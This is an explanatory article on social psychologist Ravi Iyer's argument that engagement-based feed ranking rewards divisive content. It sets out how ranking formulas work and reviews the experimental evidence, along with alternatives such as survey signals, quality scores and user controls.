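# Ravi Iyer on engagement-based ranking and what platforms should optimize instead

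## Ravi Iyer's work and how platforms rank by engagement

Ravi Iyer is a social psychologist and data scientist who works on how the design of social media affects its users and society. Most large platforms show posts in a feed, a scrolling list that software arranges for each user. The software ranks posts mainly by predicted engagement, which is how likely that user is to click on a post, like it, comment on it, share it or spend time on it. Iyer spent more than four years at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, trying to improve the company's effect on society. He now argues that ranking by engagement gives people a reason to post divisive and low-quality material. He wants platforms to rank posts instead by what users say they value, by quality, and by whether people who usually disagree with each other approve of them.

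### From political psychology to Facebook's feed

Iyer has a doctorate from the University of Southern California (USC). Most of his scholarly work concerns human values and ways to bridge divisions in society, according to USC Marshall's *Ravi Iyer*. In his introduction to Iyer's guest essay *Why Haidt and Schmidt’s Proposed Social Media Reforms Are Insufficient*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt recalls that Iyer created YourMorals.org, a research website on which Haidt has built his own work on moral psychology. Iyer also helped found Ranker, a publisher of crowdsourced lists, and build its first algorithms, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ravi Iyer*. So he had worked on ranking things by opinions people give deliberately before he joined Meta.

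Iyer described his years at Meta in an interview that Hendrix published as *A Design Code for Big Tech* (2023). He wanted to work on polarization, so he joined as a data science manager in News Feed Integrity, which dealt with harmful material in Facebook's feed. About six months later, when he had just moved his family for the job, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was winding down its work on polarization. He looked for areas where the company was still willing to act, such as elections and countries at risk of violence. He then became a research manager, which let him ask users whether their definition of hate speech matched Meta's, and often it did not. He finished on the core feed team because he had decided that he could only address these problems broadly by changing the product itself.

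Iyer is now managing director of USC's Neely Center for Ethical Leadership and Decision Making, which surveys people about their experiences on different platforms and has published a design code for platforms. He also advises the British regulator Ofcom and the Minnesota attorney general's office, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Ravi Iyer*. In January 2026 the center described a five-year partnership with the Knight Foundation that covers social media and AI tools (USC Neely Center, 2026). Iyer leads the partnership with the center's director, Nate Fast.

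### Why he calls moderation a dead end

Content moderation means finding individual posts that break a platform's rules and removing or restricting them. Iyer has publicly called it a dead end since at least March 2023, when he appeared on the podcast *Ravi Iyer on How to Improve Technology Through Design* (Jurecic, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2023).

As part of his case, Iyer argued in a Time op-ed early in the war between Israel and Hamas that moderation cannot reach most harmful content. Fact-checkers can test a post that reports an air strike on a particular church, but they can do little with one that accuses the other side of atrocities in general, since nobody can prove that something never happened anywhere. Some of these posts also document real abuses, so a platform that removes them by mistake may suppress evidence or deprive people of a warning. And someone whose post is removed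 can open a new account and try again. Iyer quotes an internal Facebook document that describes much harmful content, such as personal stories, leading questions and derision, as "often entirely unenforceable". According to the document, problematic actors shift toward such content as they learn where enforcement stops.

The other part concerns incentives. Publishers and politicians told Meta that its platforms rewarded them for being more polarizing and sensational, and Iyer took these complaints as evidence of a design flaw that moderation could not fix. He likes an analogy from the journalist Maria Ressa that compares moderation to scooping a glass of water from a dirty stream, cleaning it and pouring it back. Cleaning the water helps if someone is about to drink it, but it doesn't stop the pollution upstream.

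Iyer calls content moderation a "dead end," meaning that it will not get platforms where they want to go, but he told Hendrix, "I don't mean to say that content moderation is valueless." In Time, he called it an important tool for clear cases, such as a photograph that misrepresents an event, and recommended using it after a platform has reduced the incentive to compete for attention.

Iyer does not estimate what share of harmful posts moderation misses, and war is close to the hardest case for moderation. His claim looks weaker for spam or nudity, where the rules are easier to apply. Even if moderation does miss most harmful posts, ranking is not necessarily to blame. People at war would spread inflammatory claims on an unranked message board too, and Iyer grants that some propaganda is inevitable. To blame the feed, he needs to show that its ranking lifts such posts above others. Whether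 it could do so depends on how the ranking works.

### How a feed ranks posts

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes the procedure in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and the code that X (2026) published for its main feed follows the same steps.

When a user opens the app, the software collects candidates, which are the posts it could show. Scoring every post on the platform would take too long, so a fast and fairly crude search cuts the number down, typically to a few hundred. X draws its candidates from recent posts by accounts the user follows and from posts by strangers that seem to match the user's interests.

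A machine-learning model then estimates, for each candidate, the probability that this user will take each of several actions. Roughly, it looks for patterns in how similar users responded to similar posts in the past. Narayanan calculates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves records on more than half a million videos for the model to learn from.

Next, the software multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that sets how much the action counts, and adds up the results. This formula is the value function. With three actions it looks like this:

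score = w1·p(like) + w2·p(comment) + w3·p(share)

Here p(like) is the predicted probability that the user will like the post, w1 is the weight on a like, and the other terms work the same way. The software then sorts the candidates by score, highest first.

An invented example shows how much a ranking depends on its weights. Post A is news from a local school, and Post B attacks the other political party. The platform gives each like a weight of 1 and each comment or share a weight of 10.

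| | p(like) | p(comment) | p(share) | Score with weights 1, 10, 10 | Score with weights 1, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A: school news | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Post B: political attack | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.80 | 0.10 |

Post B ranks first with twice the score, although the user is twice as likely to like Post A. This happens even though the imaginary platform has no rule favoring political attacks. If comments and shares both carry a weight of w, Post A scores 0.20 + 0.02w and Post B scores 0.10 + 0.07w, so B ranks above A when w is greater than 2. If the platform removed the comment and share weights, as Iyer recalls Facebook doing for political posts, the school news in Post A would rank first.

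These probabilities are high to keep the arithmetic easy. Narayanan notes that on most platforms, users engage with fewer than one in a hundred recommended posts. The weights are more realistic. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that X added its working weights to its public code on August 13, 2026. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned walk-through of that code, lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link. A reply therefore counts ten times as much as a like, as in the example. According to an analysis published by New York University's CSMaP, in the formula that Twitter (now X) first released in 2023, a like counted half as much as a retweet and a reply 27 times as much. These figures go out of date quickly. Mick reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by December 2026, a like on X had a weight of 0.708.

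These weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action, and the formula contains no count of likes or reports already received. X's August weight of −234 for reporting a post therefore does not mean that one report cancels 468 likes, as people concluded. If the model predicts a one in ten thousand chance that a viewer will report a post, the report term lowers the score by 0.0234, about as much as a 5 percent chance of a like raises it. Rare actions need large weights to have much effect on the score, so a large weight on replies does not by itself prove that a platform values argument.

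### What it means to "maximize engagement"

Iyer and nine co-authors, some of them from LinkedIn and Pinterest, tried to give this subject a common vocabulary in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The paper reports on an eight-hour workshop with 18 participants. They represented seven platforms, three universities and one institute, and former employees of an eighth platform also took part. The group discussed and refined 20 draft propositions off the record, and the authors then documented the public evidence for each. Jonathan Stray, a co-author, described the result to Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, as conventional wisdom that nobody had documented publicly to this degree. The paper is therefore a good guide to what insiders believe, but it is weaker as proof, because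 outsiders cannot inspect the private results behind many of the statements, and much of the public evidence comes from one company, through documents that former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021.

The authors sort the measurements that platforms use into six kinds.

| Term | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | An action a user takes on an item | Click, like, comment, share, watch time |
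| Retention | A measure of users' active choice to come back to the platform | Daily or monthly active users, number of sessions |
| Quality metric | A score for an item that is the same whoever views it, with a clear good or bad direction | Informativeness, toxicity or spam score |
| Item-level survey | A user's answer to a question about one item | "Is this item worth your time?" |
| User-level survey | A user's answer about their overall experience, attitudes or opinions | Whether the user experienced bullying in the past week |
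| User control | A setting that changes what the user will see later | Follow, block, mute a word, "see less like this" |

Cunningham and colleagues count a like as engagement rather than a control, because other users can see it and because controls act directly on what the feed shows. Surveys differ from both in that they typically go to a random sample of users, so their answers are scarce but less skewed toward the small fraction of users who often produce most of a platform's engagement. These signals can also conflict for the same post. A user who writes an angry reply under Post B has engaged with it, but may say a minute later that it was not worth their time.

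The common charge that platforms "maximize engagement" can mean four things. It may refer to the goal of a whole company or team, such as daily active users, revenue or a smaller share of views going to posts that break the rules. It may refer to a team's goal over six to twelve months, which the company measures against a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who do not receive the team's new features. It may refer to the launch test for a single feature, an experiment of a week or two in which changes in clicks or views help decide whether everyone gets it. Or it may refer to the value function, which ranks posts by a weighted sum of predictions every time someone opens the app.

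A company can therefore truthfully say that its goal is retention while its value function consists mostly of engagement predictions. Companies substitute engagement for retention because nobody can observe how showing someone a post affects their loyalty a year later, but the software records almost immediately whether they clicked. The substitution works fairly well. Cunningham writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that in experiments comparing engagement-ranked feeds with unranked ones, users of the ranked feeds consistently return more.

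Short-term engagement and long-term retention can move in opposite directions. In 2012 YouTube began ranking videos by watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. A team that judged the change by two weeks of clicks would have rejected it. Staff have an incentive to make this kind of error because, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, companies often tie employees' performance metrics to engagement.

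No one knows exactly which weights would bring the most users back. A platform would have to run many large, long experiments to find out, so it can test only a few combinations. Estimates from past usage data are more precise but biased, because users differ in ways the data do not record. Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on the best method, but participants reported that actions that take effort or show intent, such as writing a longer comment or bookmarking a post, tend to matter more for retention than passive ones. This gives platforms a business reason to weight comments heavily, regardless of what they say.

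Engagement is only part of a real feed's ranking formula, which often has hundreds of additional terms or adjustments. X subtracts points when its model predicts that a user will block, mute or report, and in the August 2026 code it cut the score of an author's second post in a feed to 62.5 percent. Facebook adjusted its engagement score to favor friends and family. Platforms may also lower a post's rank when a classifier rates it as likely hate speech. Narayanan points out that this blurs the line between moderation and ranking, a line Iyer's slogan draws sharply.

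Stray told Hendrix that nobody has ranked by engagement alone since about 2014 or 2015. In the same conversation, Iyer agreed that companies add some quality signals but said that engagement terms still dominate. Both can be right, because the effect of the added terms depends on their size. In the invented example, a quality penalty of 0.10 would still leave the political attack ahead of the school news, 0.70 to 0.40. The order would change only if the penalty exceeded 0.40.

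## Does engagement-based ranking reward divisive and low-quality content?

Iyer makes this case at length in *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* (2023), an essay he wrote with Jonathan Stray and Puig Larrauri for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They do not claim that social media is the main cause of conflict, or that it does more harm than good. They claim that platforms make conflict worse by rewarding people who stir it up. The argument has five steps:

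1. Comments, shares and time spent do not show that a user approves of a post.
2. Divisive and low-quality posts draw more of these actions than other posts do.
3. A feed that ranks by these actions therefore shows such posts to more people.
4. Publishers and politicians notice this and produce more of them.
5. The harm therefore reaches people who never use the platform, since they live among the same publishers and politicians.

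The essay concentrates on divisive posts. Much of the evidence on low-quality ones comes from the workshop paper by Cunningham and colleagues.

### What a comment or a share reveals

A prediction that someone will reply to a post does not distinguish agreement from a fight with its author. In September and October 2024, researchers led by Ziv Epstein collected the feeds of 715 American X users, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Each user also filled in a questionnaire about 19 personal values, such as tolerance and hedonism. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to reflect their values, but posts that X's algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to clash with them. Epstein attributed the clash to replies, which made up only 6.8 percent of interactions, but the algorithm seemed to learn more from them than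 from actions users took more often.

Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes the result too broadly, as a finding that users engage more with content they disagree with. If the clash is in replies, the study gives little reason to distrust likes and reposts.

When Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, they were more likely to call a post bad if many people had reshared it. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that posts close to breaking the rules draw more engagement on average, even from people who say afterwards that they dislike them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked for them.

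People use feeds ranked by engagement more than chronological ones, though, which suggests that engagement is at least some guide to what they want. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over three months. A group that Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day. The ranked feeds in these comparisons used many factors besides engagement, so engagement can't explain the whole difference, but it probably explains some of it. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri accept that engagement is a useful but error-prone signal of value. Their argument depends only on the errors being common on sensitive subjects such as politics.

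### Whether divisive posts draw more engagement

Most studies of public posts find that engagement-based ranking rewards divisive and low-quality content. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden found in 2021 that people shared Facebook and Twitter posts about the opposing political side roughly twice as often as posts about their own. Brady and Van Bavel's meta-analysis of Twitter studies, also from 2021, found that people were 12 percent more likely to share a message for each additional word that carried both moral judgment and emotion. A 2019 internal Facebook analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality on the company's own scale.

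Cunningham and colleagues, who collected these results, warn that such correlations can mislead when they cover only the posts that users saw. A feed that ranks by both engagement and quality shows a low-quality post only if its predicted engagement is high enough to make up for its low quality. Among the posts users see, low quality and high engagement will then be correlated even if they are unrelated across the platform. Workshop participants still thought there was often enough evidence to infer a real relationship, and several had found it stronger for posts about politics and health.

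A recent experiment on X found contrary evidence. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a preprint of a study that Science published in November 2025, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to check political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features made up about a tenth of participants' feeds. These hostile posts drew no more engagement than moderate political posts, although political posts overall drew more than other posts. This suggests that engagement-based ranking would promote hostile political posts mainly because it promotes political posts in general. But X had already selected the posts partly for their predicted engagement, which would shrink any difference in engagement between hostile and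 moderate ones.

The same researchers moved hostile posts down some users' feeds and found no significant change in time spent or likes. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports slight declines in both. Either way, most of these users' engagement did not depend on hostile posts.

Averages also hide differences between users. Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, modeled what would happen if Reddit's largest politics forum ranked news articles by how likely each user was to comment. Users who normally commented on articles from credible publishers would continue to do so, while those who favored less credible publishers would see even more articles from them.

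### What happens when the ranking changes

Moehring estimates that moving from second to first place on the Reddit forum brought a post 43.6 percent more comments, so it matters which posts engagement-based ranking moves up. Facebook's internal tests provide the most direct evidence on this.

In one test, Facebook removed predicted comments and shares from the value function for political posts. Visits to the platform fell by 0.18 percent, but anger reactions to political posts fell by more than half, and bullying, inaccurate information and graphic content also declined. When Facebook moved away from engagement in ranking health posts, misinformation fell by 12 percent and negative interactions by 7 percent. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri take these figures from press reports on internal documents. They also cite a leaked experiment in which giving less weight to predicted reshares reduced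 the spread of inflammatory content in countries at risk of violence.

These tests changed the weights that Iyer blames, which no outside researcher can do on Facebook. But they are several years old, and outsiders cannot check them. A fall in anger reactions could mean that the political content people saw was less hostile, or that they saw less political content.

Researchers at Northwestern University and the University of Chicago avoided the problem of access by building the feeds themselves. William Brady and his colleagues recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans who used Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds, and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed the newest posts first, and the third reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters.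 The engagement feed amplified moral outrage and political content the most. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, it showed roughly 37 percent more of this content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80 percent more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the increase in political posts alone at 57.3 percent after the election.

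This is the cleanest outside evidence that ranking by engagement gives divisive posts more reach, because the researchers knew exactly what was in each formula. However, the engagement feed only imitated those on X and Meta's platforms, and Bluesky's users lean left. Hardly any participants engaged with the hostile posts they saw. Brady's explanation is that small groups produce most of this material and most of the engagement with it, and the algorithm then spreads it to everyone else. So divisive posts can rank high on engagement even when most people ignore them. Participants whose feed played down extreme users saw less toxic material, and after the election they said they enjoyed Bluesky more than those on the engagement feed did.

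X's real feed also favors political activists. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. The algorithmic feed contained 27 percent more posts from political activists, 22 percent more from entertainment accounts, and 58 percent fewer from news organizations. These figures are only indirect evidence about Iyer's claim, because an activist's post may not be divisive and a news outlet's may not be accurate.

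Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, was more direct in his response to Epstein's study in August 2026. He wrote that the model's reply predictions had been the largest contributor to "ragebait," or posts that provoke anger to get attention. X had since given the reply prediction a fifteenfold boost for posts by friends, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. His account is an unusual admission, though it is an executive's word rather than a published measurement.

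In a large 2020 experiment, switching users to chronological feeds raised the share of views going to untrustworthy content by 70 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram. This seems to contradict the claim that engagement-based ranking rewards low-quality content, but the ranked feeds already included quality terms, so the experiment did not test engagement-based ranking alone. According to a critique titled *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Facebook had also made temporary emergency changes after the election that reduced misinformation in its ranked feed. In a related experiment, removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds reduced the content people saw from untrustworthy sources. These results do little to weaken the claim about engagement, but they count against chronological feeds as a solution.

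### How publishers and politicians respond

In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions," prioritizing comments and reshares and putting less emphasis on time spent. That year Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the media company BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to say that under the new formula BuzzFeed's most divisive content was spreading the furthest, which gave BuzzFeed an incentive to make more of it. Peretti was in a good position to know, because BuzzFeed had built its business on constantly testing what spreads. Facebook's staff looked into it and reportedly found that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares."

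European politicians made the same complaint, calling Facebook's ranking a "hate algorithm." Ben Sasse, a former US senator, reported that several celebrities had tried to stop provoking outrage but resumed when their numbers plummeted.

Peretti had a commercial interest in how Facebook ranked BuzzFeed's work, but it was hardly flattering to admit that BuzzFeed's most divisive work did best. All of this is testimony about an incentive, and it does not show how much more divisive material publishers went on to produce. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri note that American headlines have grown angrier and more fearful over two decades, but that period begins before Facebook existed.

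The evidence on ordinary users is mixed. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* describes four studies with 7,295 participants on a simulated platform. Feeds ranked by engagement led people to overestimate how commonly others post moralized and emotional political content, and this was linked to stronger intentions to post it themselves. On Bluesky, however, eight weeks of an engagement feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. Publishers and politicians may well respond more than ordinary users, because tracking engagement is part of their work.

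They may also gain followers who stay. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow conservative accounts, many of them run by activists. People who moved back to the chronological feed did not unfollow the accounts they already followed. Extra reach can therefore leave an activist with a larger audience even after the ranking changes.

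If publishers and politicians do respond to engagement-based ranking, it almost inevitably harms some people who don't use the platform, because someone who quits Facebook still reads headlines written to do well there. There is little direct evidence of this, and most of it comes from conflict zones. In South Sudan, peacebuilders found that peers passed on hate speech from Facebook to fighters who had no internet access. This shows that harmful posts can spread offline, but not that ranking was responsible for them.

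### Why experiments rarely change polarization

Changing engagement-based ranking usually doesn't make people measurably less hostile to each other, as it should if such ranking divides them. In the 2020 experiments on Meta's platforms, chronological feeds, the removal of reshared posts and fewer posts from like-minded sources had no detectable effect on polarization. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as polarization and well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its 2018 change and found no difference in general well-being between those who had received it and those kept from receiving it for six months.

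The result on like-minded sources is consistent with Iyer's argument. He and his co-authors reject the "filter bubble" explanation, which holds that people become more polarized because feeds show them only views they already share. They cite evidence that social media broadens most users' sources of information, and that seeing opposing views can increase polarization. On their account, cutting like-minded posts should have little effect. The other two results are harder to reconcile with his argument, because those changes removed or weakened the signals he blames.

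In *What Can We Learn from the First Studies...*, Iyer and Schroeder (2023) replied that people were over-interpreting the results as absolving social media. Iyer's essay with Stray and Puig Larrauri explains that the experiments measured short-term effects on average individuals, while the three writers are concerned with incentives that affect a whole society over years. Both groups in such an experiment read posts by the same publishers, who write for the feed that nearly everyone else sees. If ranking has made those publishers more divisive, both groups are exposed to the change, so comparing them cannot detect it.

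This is a sound point about what experiments can measure, but it does not explain why seeing different posts has such a small direct effect. More targeted changes do have some effect. Piccardi and colleagues reordered the X feeds of 1,256 users for a week. Participants who saw about 91 percent fewer hostile posts than their control group ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and participants who saw 23 percent more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Becker (2025), in *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?*, gives the same figures for the version in Science. The researchers moved posts according to their content, so the study shows that hostile posts make people colder toward the other party, but not that engagement-based ranking shows them those posts.

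A much longer experiment found a similarly modest effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings for six months on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 users including a control group. On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between users' warmth toward their own party and toward the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees, but the alternatives had no effect on well-being or support for partisan violence. The researchers expect a larger effect if a whole platform changed its ranking, partly because creators would adapt, but their design could not test this.

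Gauthier and colleagues' results are harder for Iyer to explain. After seven weeks, people who had switched to X's algorithmic feed had moved 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative positions on policy and current events, but had not moved on a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization. The experiment could therefore detect a change in political attitudes, yet it showed no increase in dislike of the other side. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about parties are harder to change than opinions about the news. They also found that switching the algorithm off changed no political attitudes, perhaps because people kept following the accounts they had found through it. That may be another reason why the 2020 chronological feeds had so little effect.

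If, as Iyer replies, experiments on individuals cannot detect the main harm, they cannot confirm it either, so he can't treat a two-degree change on X as proof while setting the null results aside. His reply also makes his argument depend more on the behavior of publishers and politicians, for which the evidence is mostly testimony.

A platform could still test the claim there by removing the weights on comments and shares for everyone in some countries but not in others, then tracking what publishers and politicians post over the next year or two. If their posts became no less divisive where the weights were gone, that would be strong evidence against Iyer's claim about incentives. Researchers could run a rougher version of this test on Facebook's 2021 change to the ranking of political posts, by comparing what news outlets posted about politics before and after the change with what they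 posted on other platforms. Surveys that include people who don't use the platform would show whether any effect spreads beyond its users. The claim about reach is easier to test. Brady's Bluesky experiment would have counted against it if the engagement feed had shown no more outrage than the chronological one, and Iyer could not have blamed that result on the difficulty of changing attitudes.

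## What to rank by instead: users' answers, quality scores and approval across groups

Chronological feeds can show people even more untrustworthy content than ranked ones. Iyer would keep ranking posts but give users' answers, quality scores and approval across groups more weight in the value function.

### What people want to want

Iyer told Hendrix that surveys help platforms distinguish what people want from "what they want to want." Clicks show what people will consume, but when surveyed, people often say they want more informative, higher-quality posts than the ones they click on.

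*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates this contrast with a party. A guest finishes a bowl of potato chips and the host refills it, although the guest was hoping the host would take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine, but the host sees the same empty bowl in either case.

In their model, each user has an impulsive self, system 1, and a forward-looking self, system 2. If a post appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next post without thinking. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app. Only system 2's preferences are treated as the user's real ones.

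Suppose a user wants to see ten posts per visit on average. Each is worth 1.5 to them and takes up time worth 1, so they gain 5. Any further posts are worth nothing and still take up time, but the user keeps scrolling until a post fails to appeal to system 1. With these invented numbers, the model gives the following averages:

| Share of posts that appeal to system 1 | Unwanted posts | Posts per visit | Net value to the user |
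|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 11 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| 80% | 4 | 14 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| 90% | 9 | 19 | 5 − 9 = −4 |

As the platform shows more posts that appeal to impulse, visits get longer but the user gets less out of them. When these posts reach 90 percent of the feed, the user, deciding with system 2, expects a loss and stops opening the app. A platform that judged its feed by the length of visits would have seen steady improvement until the user quit. Kleinberg and his co-authors assume that the platform cares only about users' welfare, so a platform can make this mistake without being greedy.

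Longer visits can also be good for the user, who may now want 20 posts instead of ten. The platform can't tell from visit length alone whether the user is better off, so Iyer proposes asking people.

People's survey answers can mislead too, because some may describe the reader they would like to be. An evening of silly videos is not necessarily a failure of self-control, and Kleinberg and colleagues warn against assuming that everything that appeals to system 1 makes users worse off. This is a reason to rank by survey answers as well as engagement, rather than drop engagement entirely.

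### Turning a few answers into a ranking

A platform can't ask every user about every post, so it surveys a small random sample and trains a model on the answers to predict how any user would answer about any post. Platforms predict clicks with the same method. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe said they were already using such surveys.

The prediction then becomes another term in the value function. In the earlier example, the political attack (Post B) beat the school news (Post A) by 0.80 to 0.40. Suppose the platform adds a prediction that the user will call the post worth their time, with a weight of 2. If the prediction is 0.6 for Post A and 0.2 for Post B, the scores become:

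Post A: 0.40 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.6

Post B: 0.80 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.2

The school news now ranks first, although the platform still counts comments and shares as heavily as before.

Real predictions are rarely this informative. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4 percent of the variation in those answers. A model this weak would usually give the two posts more similar predictions. If it gave them 0.45 and 0.35, the political attack would still rank first, with a score of 1.5 against 1.3, and the platform would need a weight above 4 to reverse the order.

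Even so, predicted answers can change what people see. When Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12 percent during a 15-day test. This figure comes from a leaked document and does not measure whether users were happier with their feeds.

Users' answers depend heavily on how a platform words the question. Workshop participants had often found large differences between asking people whether they like a post and asking whether it is good for the world. They also said it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding."

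This sensitivity lets companies steer the result. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can test wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. If so, Facebook was partly using the survey to support a judgment it had already made.

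A company also has a commercial reason to choose questions that predict whether users will return. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a survey that Meta tested on a video feed. It asked people how likely they were to return to the platform to view more posts like the one they had just seen. The researchers collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. Adding these answers to a model that predicted whether users would come back the next day raised its accuracy from 78 to 83 percent. Adding answers to "Was this video worth your time?" left it at 78 percent.

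Meta then trained a model to predict answers to the new question, and used it to move some videos up and others down. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03 percent, views of content that users had reported fell by 1.36 percent, and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6 percent. The gains are small but suggest that predicted answers can improve a feed without reducing visits. The researchers say that such short tests cannot show that users benefit in the long run.

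The new question asks people to forecast their own behavior, though, and people can be very likely to return to something they wish they didn't want. Asking whether something was "worth your time" is closer to what Iyer means by wanting to want it, but the answers didn't help predict next-day visits. They may matter over longer periods, since several platforms at the workshop said at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention. Still, a company that cares mainly about next-day visits has little reason to prefer Iyer's kind of question.

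Meta reports in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) that user surveys have improved recommendations in Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. It lists bias in how it samples users and delivers surveys among the remaining problems.

### Controls and one-tap feedback

Users can also tell a platform what they want without a survey, by muting a word or asking to see less of something. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) calls such controls the most robust way to learn what users value in the long term, when the data exist. But most platforms at the workshop said that no more than a few percent of users use them, apart from controls for following accounts. Defaults have a much larger effect. A 2021 Meta document reported that 0.72 percent of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35 percent left them hidden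 when that was the default.

People are more likely to use a control that appears on every post and takes one tap. Facebook tested adding feedback from such controls, including the X in a post's corner, to a model that predicts whether a user will dislike a post. According to a 2022 analysis, this raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3 percent and ratings of whether posts led to useful political discussions by 4.3 percent. The spread of viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 percent.

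These results support Iyer's view that a platform can learn what users value from signals other than comments and shares. But the users who give this feedback are not a random sample, and some report or block posts to hurt an opponent. Platforms can limit how much such signals count, or give less weight to users who abuse them.

### When users prefer their own side

Ranking by survey answers would not necessarily make a feed less divisive, even if the surveys were perfectly accurate. For each of 806 Twitter users, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets in the person's engagement-ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts they followed. They asked each person whether they wanted to see tweets like these. Overall, people wanted to see the ranked tweets very slightly more than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted to see the ranked political tweets 0.18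 standard deviations less.

The researchers used the answers to build a third feed from the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the reader's own side also fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same.

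Milli and her co-authors had only about 20 tweets per person to work with, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them. In a larger pool, people might have found civil tweets from the other side that they wanted to read. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favoring those without hostility, the feed became much less hostile toward the other side without becoming more one-sided. They also cite an earlier Facebook study that found the opposite for race and religion, where ranking by stated preferences made people's feeds less dominated by their own group.

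The result still shows a gap in Iyer's contrast. Asking people what they want to want helps with their own lapses of self-control, but someone may decide on reflection that they enjoy reading attacks on the other party. The harm that most worries Iyer falls on other people, and readers may not consider it when they say what they want.

### Scoring posts for quality

A quality metric avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on the reader's preferences. Paid raters may assign the score, or a classifier may learn to imitate them. Some platforms use simpler measures, such as how much traffic a website gets from elsewhere. YouTube predicts whether raters would call a video authoritative or sensationalist, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice.

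Facebook randomly assigned some users to a "minimal integrity holdout," whose ranking formula left out many quality terms. According to Cunningham and colleagues, these users were more active by most measures after a month and viewed about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

A launch test of a week or two would probably have favored removing the quality terms. YouTube found a similar pattern when it lowered the rank of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a holdout group. Iyer told Hendrix that it is hard to convince colleagues that a change that hurts their current metrics will be worthwhile in two years.

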